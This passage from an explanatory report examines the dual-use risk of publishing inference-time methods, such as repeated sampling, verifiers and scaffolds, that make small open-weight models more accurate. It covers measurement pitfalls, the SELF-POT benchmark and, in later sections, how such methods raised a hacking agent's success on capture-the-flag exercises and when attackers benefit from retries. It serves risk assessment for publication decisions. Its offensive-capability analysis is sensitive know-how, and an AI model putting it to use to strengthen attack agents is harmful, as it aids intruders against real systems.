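# Dual-use risks of publishing methods that make small open-weight language models more accurate

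## Small open models, methods that improve them, and why publication raises a dual-use question

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Small ones, with up to roughly 30 billion parameters, fit on a single consumer machine. They make more mistakes than the large models that companies serve over the internet, and researchers regularly publish ways to narrow the gap without retraining, such as writing a better prompt, making ten attempts instead of one, or using a program to check the answers. Most of these methods work on many kinds of tasks, so one that helps a student repair broken code on a laptop may also help someone running the same model privately to prepare a fraud or a break-in. Whoever publishes the method cannot control who uses it.

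### Open weights and local use

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most developers who publish a model's weights keep back the training code and data, although people often call such models "open source". The weights are enough to use a model. OpenAI says users may download its open-weight gpt-oss models, run them on their own infrastructure, adapt them and redistribute them.

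When a model runs locally, the user's own machine does the computing. Prompts and answers never leave that machine, and it needs no internet connection after the download. Current small models run well this way. On 20 November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the 26-billion-parameter Inkling 2 Mini. Faisal (2026), in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*, reported that it runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory and that anyone can download the weights from the hosting site Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, described it building a flight simulator during a flight. Three months earlier, Meta had released Muse Glimmer, which Dent (2026), in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*, called light enough for one machine.

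Keeping data private is a real benefit of running a model locally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese model developer Z.AI, cites sensitive data that must stay on the premises, as well as places with poor connectivity. But the same privacy prevents the developer from controlling how the model is used. When a company keeps the weights and sells access, every request passes through its servers, so it can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, ban accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that open weights remove these options because nobody else sees the prompts, and a user who holds the file can switch off any filter that came with it.

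In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI had written in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could neither add further mitigations nor revoke access after release.

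Halting downloads slows a model's spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier for casual malicious users. However, a determined person will find a copy that someone else stored or rehosted.

Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open models is mostly a concern with well-resourced actors, because serving and adapting those models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A 9-billion-parameter model does not require such resources. Its misuse is limited largely by its poor performance, and the methods below make it more accurate.

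### Getting more out of a fixed model

Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into an output. Inference-time methods improve a model's answers at this stage without changing its weights. Many papers use the term "test-time scaling" for those that use extra computation on each question.

The simplest methods change only the prompt. Suppose a user asks how much change a customer gets from £20 after buying three notebooks at £4.35 each. A small model may immediately output a wrong figure. If told to work step by step, it first writes the total, £13.05, and then the difference, £6.95. This is called chain-of-thought prompting. Variants have the model write a plan first or split the problem into easier parts.

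In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same task several times. The attempts differ because the software picks each word partly at random. For a sum like the one above, the user can keep the most common answer. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested this kind of voting on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 70.1% with one attempt to 80.9% with sixteen, but it had to generate sixteen times as much text.

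Voting fails when two correct answers rarely look alike, as with computer programs. Users can instead select an answer with a verifier, which is anything that distinguishes correct attempts from wrong ones, such as a test suite, a rule or another model. For example, a user who wants a function that sorts dates can run each candidate on a few known cases and keep one that passes. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter coding model eight attempts, used visible tests to select one, and graded it on hidden tests. The model matched a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on one benchmark (77.8% against 77.9%) and beat it on three others, using less than a quarter of the memory. A 3-billion-parameter model with eight attempts still scored below the large model on two of the four benchmarks.

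In self-revision, a model lists the faults in its own draft and then rewrites the draft. This has performed poorly on small models. Mirzaei compared three rounds of self-revision with voting, using the same amount of generated text for each. On a 7-billion-parameter model, revision scored 3.6 points lower than voting on school mathematics and 6.3 points lower on competition problems. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a paper on improving such methods, also acknowledges that a correction can introduce new errors.

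A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. With a calculator attached, the model only has to pass on the right numbers for the notebook sum instead of working it out itself. Scaffolds also let models act, for example by sending messages or editing files, and that limits the use of repeated attempts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that an action may change the environment, which would make it impossible to discard a flawed attempt and try again. In their agent tests, the model therefore drafted several plans and carried out only one.

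For methods that choose among finished attempts, Yang and colleagues split the result into two factors:

accuracy = coverage × conversion

Coverage is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt is correct. Conversion is the share of those covered tasks on which a correct attempt is the one submitted. Separating the two shows where a method gains or loses. Yang and colleagues took the programs that five low-cost models had already written, three for each of 500 task-and-model pairs. When each model judged its own three programs, 376 of the submissions were correct, compared with 453 when the choice was based on the example cases printed in the task. The programs were the same, so coverage was identical and the whole difference was in conversion. A weak verifier can be worse than none. With eight attempts by Mirzaei's smallest model on the school problems, counting votes gave 79.3%, while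 asking the model to pick its best answer gave 71.3%.

Choosing among a model's attempts doesn't help when every attempt is wrong. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives this limit as a reason to let the verifier guide the model as it writes. So voting and selection mostly make a model more reliable at things it already does occasionally. Scaffolds are a partial exception, because a tool can supply information or skill that the model lacks.

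Fine-tuning and distillation instead improve small models by changing their weights. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on additional data, such as a collection of contracts for a model that will draft contracts. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Both methods require someone to assemble data, train the model and distribute the new weights.

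### How a published method differs from a released model

Dual-use research has beneficial uses but can also be misused to cause harm. The dual-use debate about open models usually concerns the release of weights. Publishing an inference-time method raises a related problem that differs in three ways.

A published method works on models that people have already downloaded. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy as an attacker might and concluded that it stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold for biological and chemical risk and for cyber risk. Such a test reflects the techniques available at the time. If a later method makes the same weights more capable, the result may no longer hold, and the developer cannot withdraw the release.

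The method needs no training run, so the user doesn't have to collect data or provide the extra memory that training takes. The only drawback is a longer running time.

A method can be described on a page of text, which makes it harder to withdraw than a file of many gigabytes that a hosting site can remove. The description survives in papers, posts and people's memories, and a competent programmer can rebuild the method from it. Mirzaei implemented each published method from the description in its original paper and ran the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models on one server without a graphics processor. Withholding the code therefore delays a capable reader less than withholding weights would.

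Other features of methods favour publishing. A selection procedure contains no dangerous knowledge. Defenders can use it too. Tse and colleagues point to security teams that run open models on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. Voting over several attempts has been common knowledge since 2022, so one more variant may add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing tools already allow.

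### One paper's impact statement

*Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, a 2025 paper from Qualcomm AI Research by Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic, states the dual-use dilemma in a single paragraph. The researchers taught small models to repair faulty Python programs through a text editor. At each turn, the model issues one short editing command, the editor runs the program against its tests, and the model sees the result before issuing its next command. The method combines tool use with training, because the models needed fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful repairs, to use the editor well. First-try repairs rose from 1.3% to 7.8% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 6.9% to 13.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model, but fell from 33.4% to 21.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

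In their impact statement, the authors call powerful technologies "inherently dual-use" and list possible harms, such as AI-assisted attacks, misinformation and concentration of power. They argue that most of these harms come from the most capable "frontier" models, so their own work does not meaningfully add to them, except perhaps by spreading capabilities. Better reasoning in small models may widen access to AI, and they hope "that this effect offsets the potential risk of proliferation to bad actors".

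For this result, the calm seems justified. A model that repairs one in seven faulty exercises in basic Python would be of little use to a criminal. But the reasoning does not depend on the size of the gain, and would have been the same if the repair rate had risen to 90%. The exception is also more important than its place in the paragraph suggests, because a better small model could do harm mainly by spreading capabilities to people whom no company can monitor. Whether wider access offsets that harm is partly an empirical question, and the paper's experiments measured only code repair, so its use of the word "hope" was at least candid.

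### An invented example and the decisions it raises

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to make the decisions easier to follow. A university group has a method that makes a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model attempt each task ten times and uses a checker to choose one attempt. The checker runs tests where they exist and otherwise has a second small model score the attempts.

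On the group's programming tasks, the model gets 30% of single attempts right. With ten attempts, at least one is right on 60% of the tasks, and the checker submits a right one on three quarters of those tasks, so accuracy rises to 45%. If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of ten succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. That is 65% for a task the model gets right one time in ten, just under 10% for a task it gets right one time in a hundred, and zero for a task it never gets right.

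The group can publish the written description, the scaffold code and the checker, together or separately. Before it does, its members, their reviewers and their funder have several things to settle:

1. How much of the rise from 30% to 45% comes from the method, and how much from the extra computing?
2. Does the gain carry over to harmful tasks? A fair answer depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance out of it in a test.
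3. Who could run ten attempts and a checker at home, and at what cost? A RAND paper on low-compute models bears on this.
4. What could the same people already do with other models, search engines or paid services?
5. Do the benefits of publishing outweigh the risk that remains?
6. Should the group publish everything at once, keep part of it back, or choose a staged release, which means publishing in parts over time while watching for misuse?
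7. What should the paper declare, given that some conferences have rules on the matter?
8. How far can the group rely on safeguards that others maintain? For those inside the model the test is tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives when a user can alter the model. Outside it there are hosting platforms, the law and the defences of likely targets.

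## Measuring how much a method adds

The hypothetical university group reports that its method raises accuracy from 30% to 45%. Part of that gain may come from extra computing, because ten attempts use ten times as much as one, and a much simpler use of the same computing might have raised accuracy as much. The gain also depends on how well the checker chooses among the attempts and on which tasks the group picked. A few formulas and a well-planned set of runs can separate these influences.

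### Coverage

For k independent attempts at a task, each with probability p of success, the formula used earlier for ten attempts becomes

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the group tries its method on a second batch of tasks, each with p = 0.2. All ten attempts at a task fail 11% of the time, so coverage is 89%. If the checker then submits a correct attempt on 70% of the covered tasks, final accuracy is 0.89 × 0.70, or about 62%. Picking one of the ten attempts at random would leave accuracy at 20%, the same as a single attempt. All 42 points of the gain therefore depend on having a checker, and a perfect checker would add another 27.

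The formula applies to one task at a time, so using an average success rate can give the wrong coverage. On the group's original tasks, single attempts succeed 30% of the time. With p = 0.3, the formula gives 97% coverage for ten attempts, but the group measured 60%. Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain the gap. A model that succeeds half the time on 60% of the tasks, and never on the rest, also averages 30%, and ten attempts cover just under 60% of the tasks.

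Hard tasks also take many more attempts. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, an even chance of at least one success takes about three attempts at p = 0.2, 69 at p = 0.01 and 693 at p = 0.001. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the result as a plateau, where each new problem often takes exponentially more computing once the easy ones are solved.

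Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate coverage from recorded attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct, the standard unbiased estimate of coverage with k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n recorded ones are all wrong. With one success in twenty attempts, a random ten include that success half the time, so pass@10 is 50%. The tempting shortcut is to set p = 1/20 in the coverage formula, which gives only 40%. Over many repetitions the shortcut comes out too low, while the pass@k estimate averages out to the true value. Researchers compute it for each task and then take the mean.

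Pass@k measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It equals accuracy only for a user who can recognise a correct attempt every time. Someone whose program either runs or crashes comes close to that, unlike someone who needs a correct medical answer and cannot check it.

### Voting and revision

For three attempts at a question with two possible answers, a majority vote is correct with probability

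p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the majority answer from three independent attempts is correct with probability 0.648 when p = 0.6 and 0.352 when p = 0.4. Voting makes the model's most common answer more frequent, whether or not that answer is right. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, provided the wrong attempts disagree with each other. A benchmark average hides these opposite effects because it combines questions where voting helped with questions where it hurt.

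Revision also works in both directions. Let p be the accuracy of the first drafts, r the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and d the share of correct drafts that it damages. Yang and colleagues give the change in accuracy as

(1 − p)r − pd

Revision improves accuracy only when p, the model's accuracy before revision, is below r/(r + d), where r is the share of wrong drafts that revision corrects and d is the share of correct drafts that it makes wrong. If r is 20% and d is 10%, a model with 30% accuracy gains 11 percentage points and a model with 80% accuracy loses 4.

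In one set of tests on 60 mathematics problems, models rarely repaired wrong drafts or damaged correct ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired two of its 14 wrong drafts, one of which had run out of space before reaching an answer, and damaged none of its 46 correct ones. Qwen3-Next repaired none of its 29 wrong drafts and damaged one of its 31 correct ones. *Refining Over Resampling* tracks both repairs (recovery) and damage (regression) on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and reports each method's computing use alongside its accuracy.

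### SELF-POT

Most earlier comparisons of these methods covered one domain, usually mathematics. SELF-POT, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, covers four and counts the dollar cost of every model call, including calls in which a model judges or criticises answers. Its 350 tasks are 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming contest problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line jobs. The team fixed the list before running any method on it, so nobody could pick tasks that favoured a particular method.

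The five models were GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B. The team called them "low-cost" because providers charge little per token of text. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters and GPT-OSS has 120 billion, so neither is small, and the low prices of the other three do not show that they are small. SELF-POT is therefore better evidence on how to measure a gain than on how much a 9-billion-parameter model would gain.

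Each model first answered once. With up to twice the budget of a single answer, it wrote two answers, and one was chosen by a vote in mathematics or by the number of printed example cases passed in programming. With up to four times the budget, it either wrote three answers and judged them itself, or criticised its answer and revised it. In the app and command-line tasks, it compared plans before carrying one out, and revised by reviewing its progress every two steps. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next were tested on revision, because the other models could not hold a full critique in memory.

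The table gives the average change from answering once, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Parallel, up to 2× budget | Parallel, up to 4× budget | Revision, up to 4× budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The +0.7 in mathematics does not test voting, because two votes cannot break a tie and so the earlier answer always won. The +4.0 is more informative, but its 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7, and each model attempted each task only once under each arrangement.

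In programming, the larger budget lowered the score. Answering once had solved 419 of the 500 model-and-task pairs, but the judge's selections solved only 376. The judge often failed to return a valid choice, and the software then submitted nothing. When Yang and colleagues reran the selection on the saved programs, keeping the first available program whenever the judge failed solved 437. Selecting with the printed example cases solved 453 of the 457 pairs for which a correct program existed. Depending on the selection rule, a paper could therefore report a loss of 8.6 percentage points or a gain of 6.8 from the same programs. Selecting with the example cases also cost 12% to 49% less, depending on the model, because it didn't use the judge.

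Selecting the correct answer was harder for mathematics problems, which come without example cases to run. Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted a correct answer to only 30, compared with 31 when it answered each problem once. Across all five models, judging with a fallback gave 186 correct submissions and voting gave 182 on the same 292 sets of answers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

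Selection is not always the weak point. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. Extra work in the later stages brought diminishing returns, and generating a wider variety of early ideas looked like a better use of computing. A group that reports only final accuracy cannot tell whether its weak point is selection or the variety of its early ideas.

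MiniMax failed to produce a usable plan or choice in 159 of 160 workflows, and GPT-OSS failed in 117 when it drafted two plans, so their workflow scores mainly measure whether they can follow the required format. Flash usually could, and its completed workflows rose from 78 to 82 with two plans and 81 with four. Reviewing its own progress reduced the total to 55, one of the few differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for 44 comparisons. There is therefore fair evidence that frequent self-review harms this kind of work, but much weaker evidence that comparing plans does. A user who fixed the format problem might get a different result.

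Yang and colleagues also compared the cheap models with Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model answering once. In mathematics, Opus solved 57 of 60 problems at about 10 cents each, while Flash with the fourfold budget solved 52 at about 18 cents each. Opus completed 148 workflows, and Flash completed at most 82. Extra attempts were unnecessary in programming, where Flash solved 99 of 100 problems on the first try for 1.3 cents each.

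### Small models against much larger ones

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model outscored a much larger one on one mathematics benchmark but not on a harder one. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and a budget of 512 samples per problem scored 72.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, reasoning step by step but answering once, scored 71.4%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is harder, the small model solved three of 30 problems (10.0%) and the large one solved seven (23.3%). The small model had solved five with a smaller sampling budget.

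A separate "process reward model", which scores each step of a solution, guided the small model's search and helped to select its answer. Without the reward model, the small model scored 26.0% on MATH-500 when answering once and 39.0% with voting. With the reward model, it scored 66.2% even with a budget below 512. The reward models that Liu and colleagues tested had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and some did worse than plain voting when paired with an unfamiliar model. A 32-billion-parameter model also had to extract the 1-billion-parameter model's final answers, because some were not in the required format. Describing the result as "a 1B model beats a 405B model" is therefore misleading, because the system contained several models.

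The large model also had no reward model. When Liu and colleagues gave reward models to a 72-billion-parameter model, its score rose from 83.8% to 91.8%, though weaker models gained more points.

The models in that study are now old. In May 2026, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reported a score of 91.9% on the 2025 AIME for an 8-billion-parameter model using extra inference. The score shows how much small models have improved, but not how much the inference method contributed, since the underlying model was also much better.

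A cleaner comparison comes from Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, who tested models that answer questions about images. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B and a model eight times larger, Qwen3-VL-32B, with and without an instruction to think step by step. On LogicVista, a test of visual logic, the results were:

| Model | Answer only | Step by step |
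|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.4% | 66.5% |

With the instruction, the small model beat the large model without it by 13 points, and also beat it on two of the other four benchmarks. But when the large model was given the same instruction, it led by 9 points, so the large model without the instruction is clearly a weak baseline. The small model also took 5.9 seconds per question, compared with 0.2 seconds for the large model without the instruction. The slower speed may be acceptable to someone whose machine cannot hold the larger model.

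The gain also did not extend to every model and task. Thinking step by step lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on RealWorldQA, which tests perception of everyday scenes, from 71.8% to 69.8%, and it did not improve the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on LogicVista. Sammani and colleagues conclude that small models benefit most, provided they follow instructions well.

The strongest 2026 comparison for text models under 30 billion parameters is by Galanti and colleagues. In it, a 7-billion-parameter coding model given eight attempts matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter model given only one. This shows what a person limited to the smaller model could achieve, but not what the method would add to the larger one.

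Scaffolds need to be measured separately, because testing a model's weights alone may not reveal what a scaffold adds. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) gave small models simple scaffolds, then trained student models on records of the scaffolds at work. The scaffolded models performed significantly better than the students. Gai and colleagues also proved, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that a program calling a model repeatedly can solve problems that no single pass through a network of fixed depth can. One such problem is determining whether a chain of links connects two points when the model can look up only one link at a time.

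### Errors in reported gains

The usual baseline is a single attempt by the model alone, which nearly any use of extra computing beats. A more demanding test compares the method with the simplest known alternative that uses the same amount of computing. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compares its selector with taking the first answer, letting the model choose the most consistent answer, and taking the longest answer. If taking the longest answer works just as well, the selector has added nothing. More computing can also make results worse. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared methods on eight open-weight models, mostly large ones. Beam search develops several partial answers at once, and increasing their number left accuracy flat or reduced it. A paper should therefore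 report results for several amounts of computing, not only the most favourable one.

Studies often leave out the computing used to select an answer. Yang and colleagues list seven earlier studies that used a model to judge answers, and five of them did not count the judge's calls in the computing budget. Those calls can use a lot of computing. In one of the team's trial runs, a model used 58,173 tokens to produce a 255-character critique. In the invented example, a second model reads all ten attempts whenever no tests exist. If reading an attempt takes as much computing as writing one, the method then uses twenty times the computing of a single attempt, and the group should compare it with a simpler method given the same amount.

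Some methods require preparation before the model is used. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found that small models are poor at checking answers, even in simple arithmetic, and that letting them write and run code for the check largely solves this. With their method, a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on a mathematics benchmark. But they had first used examples from a larger teacher model to train the small model to check answers. Anyone reproducing the result from the written description would need that teacher or the trained checker.

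Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, can distort a measured gain in either direction. A model that has memorized the answers may already score too high for a method to improve the result. Repeated sampling may also inflate the gain by producing a partly memorized solution that looks like reasoning. SELF-POT excluded every task that a model had seen during the benchmark's development, but the models could still have seen tasks in earlier training. Its programming problems come from contests held between August 2023 and April 2025, before any of the five models was released, so Flash's score of 99 out of 100 may reflect skill, memorization or both. Using problems written after a model's release avoids this uncertainty.

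A method can also fit a benchmark too closely without contamination. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a hosted model. The strongest scaffolds turned regularities in the test questions into fixed rules and solving programs. The gains were large and statistically solid, but such scaffolds may do little for tasks without the same regularities. Researchers could check for this by holding back an entire type of task until the method is final.

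Failed runs can change a result more than the method does. In SELF-POT, GLM-5 had a correct program for 88 of the 100 programming tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55. In 27 of the other cases, the judge returned no valid choice. Dropping those 27 tasks as technical failures would raise its score from 55% to 75%, above the 66% GLM-5 scored when answering once. Yang and colleagues counted missing answers as wrong, which is right for a claim about how well a method works as it stands.

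The group should report accuracy with technical failures counted as wrong and, for estimating risk, accuracy after obvious faults are fixed. Technical failures are often easy for a user at home to fix. Six of Opus 5.5's seven programming failures occurred only because the test machine lacked a common software library, and installing it raised the model's score from 93% to 99%.

### Compute-equivalent gain

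Fifteen points on one benchmark may be a bigger advance than thirty on another. To compare methods across benchmarks, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed expressing each improvement as an amount of training. They call the measure compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C, without the method.
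2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same C, with the method.
3. Estimate the training computing C′ that a model without the method would need to reach that second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Training compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so if the hypothetical group's 9-billion-parameter model matched a single attempt by a 27-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text, the gain would be about 3.

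One real case is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, so the gain there was 1.

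Davidson and colleagues found that most of the methods they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computing would. On a mathematics benchmark, having a trained verifier choose among 100 solutions was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the model's original training computing, but each answer then took 200 times as much computing to produce. Chain-of-thought prompting was equivalent to about a ninefold increase on two sets of mathematical word problems. It needed no training but took up to ten times as much computing to run. The team worked from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single figure.

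The measure is appealing for decisions about publication because it estimates how much larger a model the reader of a paper would otherwise have needed. But a gain of 20 from a calculator does not make a model equivalent to one 20 times larger overall, because a calculator improves arithmetic, while more training improves most skills. The measure also leaves out the cost of running the method. It cannot be used when a scaffold lets a model do something it could not do before, such as operate laboratory equipment, because no amount of extra training would give the model without the scaffold a score to compare.

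How much a method adds can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the measure to training methods, replaces the single number with a function of the computing used, because some improvements grow with scale. Among inference-time methods, chain-of-thought prompting helped larger models more in the work that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, while search with reward models helped smaller models more in tests by Liu and colleagues. A gain measured on a 70-billion-parameter model is therefore poor evidence of the gain on a 9-billion-parameter one.

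*Forecasting Future Gains Due to Post-Training Enhancements* attempts to predict future progress with this measure. It lists problems with the metric and reliance on an ill-defined "average task" among its serious limitations, and recommends measuring performance directly on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities.

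## Testing whether the gain carries over to harmful tasks

Ten attempts and a checker raise the hypothetical group's 9-billion-parameter model from 30% to 45% on programming tasks. That result alone cannot show whether the method would help with a break-in, a propaganda campaign or a biological attack. Repeated sampling with a checker adds much to a task mainly when three conditions hold:

1. The model sometimes completes the task without help.
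2. The user can cheaply tell a success from a failure.
3. The user can repeat a failed attempt from the same starting position.

None of these features depends on whether the task is harmful, so a harmless task that shares them can stand in for a harmful one in a test. Researchers call such a substitute a proxy.

### The conditions in numbers

Suppose the group picks a public hacking exercise as its proxy and finds that a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. If a checker picks out the success three times in four, the overall chance falls to 14%. If a failed attempt alerts the target and prevents further attempts, the attacker's chance stays at 2%. If the model has no chance of succeeding on a single attempt, more attempts don't help.

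The 18% is for a single exercise. If the 2% were an average over easy and hard exercises, coverage would be lower. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this holds for any mix of difficulties. They also show that coverage cannot exceed the share of exercises the model can solve at all, however many attempts it makes.

A score of zero on harmful tasks means little without the number of attempts behind it, because a model can fail many times in a row at a task it sometimes solves. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a set of reasoning problems that a model had failed 128 times in a row. Another 128 attempts at each, using plain repeated sampling, solved about 19% of them. Similarly, 100 straight failures on a task are compatible with a 3% chance of success per attempt, which would produce such a streak about 5% of the time. At that rate, ten attempts would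 have a 26% chance of at least one success.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) report real results for a model of the group's size. They gave the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B 32 attempts at each of 189 harmless command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing software. They then had different models read the attempts and choose one. The table gives the share of tasks on which the chosen attempt was correct.

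| Who chooses among the 32 attempts | TBLite (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| A perfect checker | 85.0% | 56.2% |

Coverage doubled on the easier set and more than doubled on the harder one, but the small model's own choices achieved less than half of the possible gain on either set. On one task it succeeded once in 32 attempts and then rated 31 of the 32 as successes. On another it predicted an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 times, so asking a small model what it can do is no substitute for testing it. Every attempt ran in a fresh copy of the environment, so the tests met the condition about repeating failures by design, but a real target may not meet it.

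A small model's main weakness here is that it judges its own work poorly. That weakness would not matter on a harmful task where the user can easily see whether the model succeeded.

### Hacking exercises

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, give two reasons to expect attackers to benefit from extra attempts. The outcome of a break-in is often obvious, because the intruder either gains access or does not, and a successful attack can pay for a great deal of computing.

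They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model at the upper end of the small range, in a scaffold that let it run commands. The tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver analyses supplied material to find and submit a hidden string. The main test used 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students, and another 54 were set aside for development. A single attempt, with up to 20 rounds of commands, succeeded 58% of the time.

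Wei and colleagues then tried to improve the agent in five ways, without any stronger model, human expertise or outside information:

- Repeated sampling gave the agent up to ten fresh attempts.
- Longer attempts allowed up to 30 rounds of commands.
- Prompt refinement had the model rewrite its instructions after each failure and start again.
- Self-training fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts at the development exercises.
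- Workflow refinement had the model propose new versions of its scaffold, which the team scored on the development exercises.

Self-training changes the weights. The other four are inference-time methods.

Eight hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, raised success by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 0.58 to above 0.81. Renting that much computing cost less than $36. Prompt refinement produced the largest gain, ahead of plain repeated sampling. Mirzaei and Yang and colleagues found that self-revision often lowered scores, but it probably helped here because an exercise rejects a wrong string, so the model revises only after a real failure and never spoils a correct answer.

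The other methods had clearer limits. Agents given more rounds sometimes got stuck repeating one command. Training for five passes on only 33 successful attempts improved results on the test exercises, but after ten passes the model's attempts became more alike, and it then gained less from making many attempts.

The size of the gain depended heavily on whether the attacker could reset the target and try again. A file copied to the attacker's own machine is the same on the hundredth attempt as on the first, but a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords. If the target cannot be reset, the attacker cannot use repeated sampling or prompt refinement, so only the single-attempt score matters. The attacker can still train the model or improve its scaffold beforehand, but Wei and colleagues found that this takes more computing and a set of practice tasks, so a small budget produces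 less improvement. An attacker who does not care which of many identical systems is compromised can partly avoid the limit, because each system allows a fresh attempt.

These results are good evidence that a cheap method can carry over to security work, but weaker evidence about real attacks, because every exercise had a solution by design and the agent was told there was a hidden string to find. The main set also has only 36 exercises, so each one changes the score by almost three percentage points. More attempts and more rounds raised scores on two harder sets, 200 challenges from a university competition and 40 from professional-style contests, though each further increase helped less. The 32-billion-parameter model already solved more than half of the main exercises unaided, so a 9-billion-parameter model that solves 2% of them would start with far less ability for the method to improve.

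Wei and colleagues also go too far in writing that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". The claim holds once there is an attack to test, which either works or fails, but it is much less true of the earlier step of finding an unknown flaw in a program.

### Finding flaws in real software

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within two days, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that cheap models already had much of this skill. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose product uses AI to find and repair vulnerabilities.

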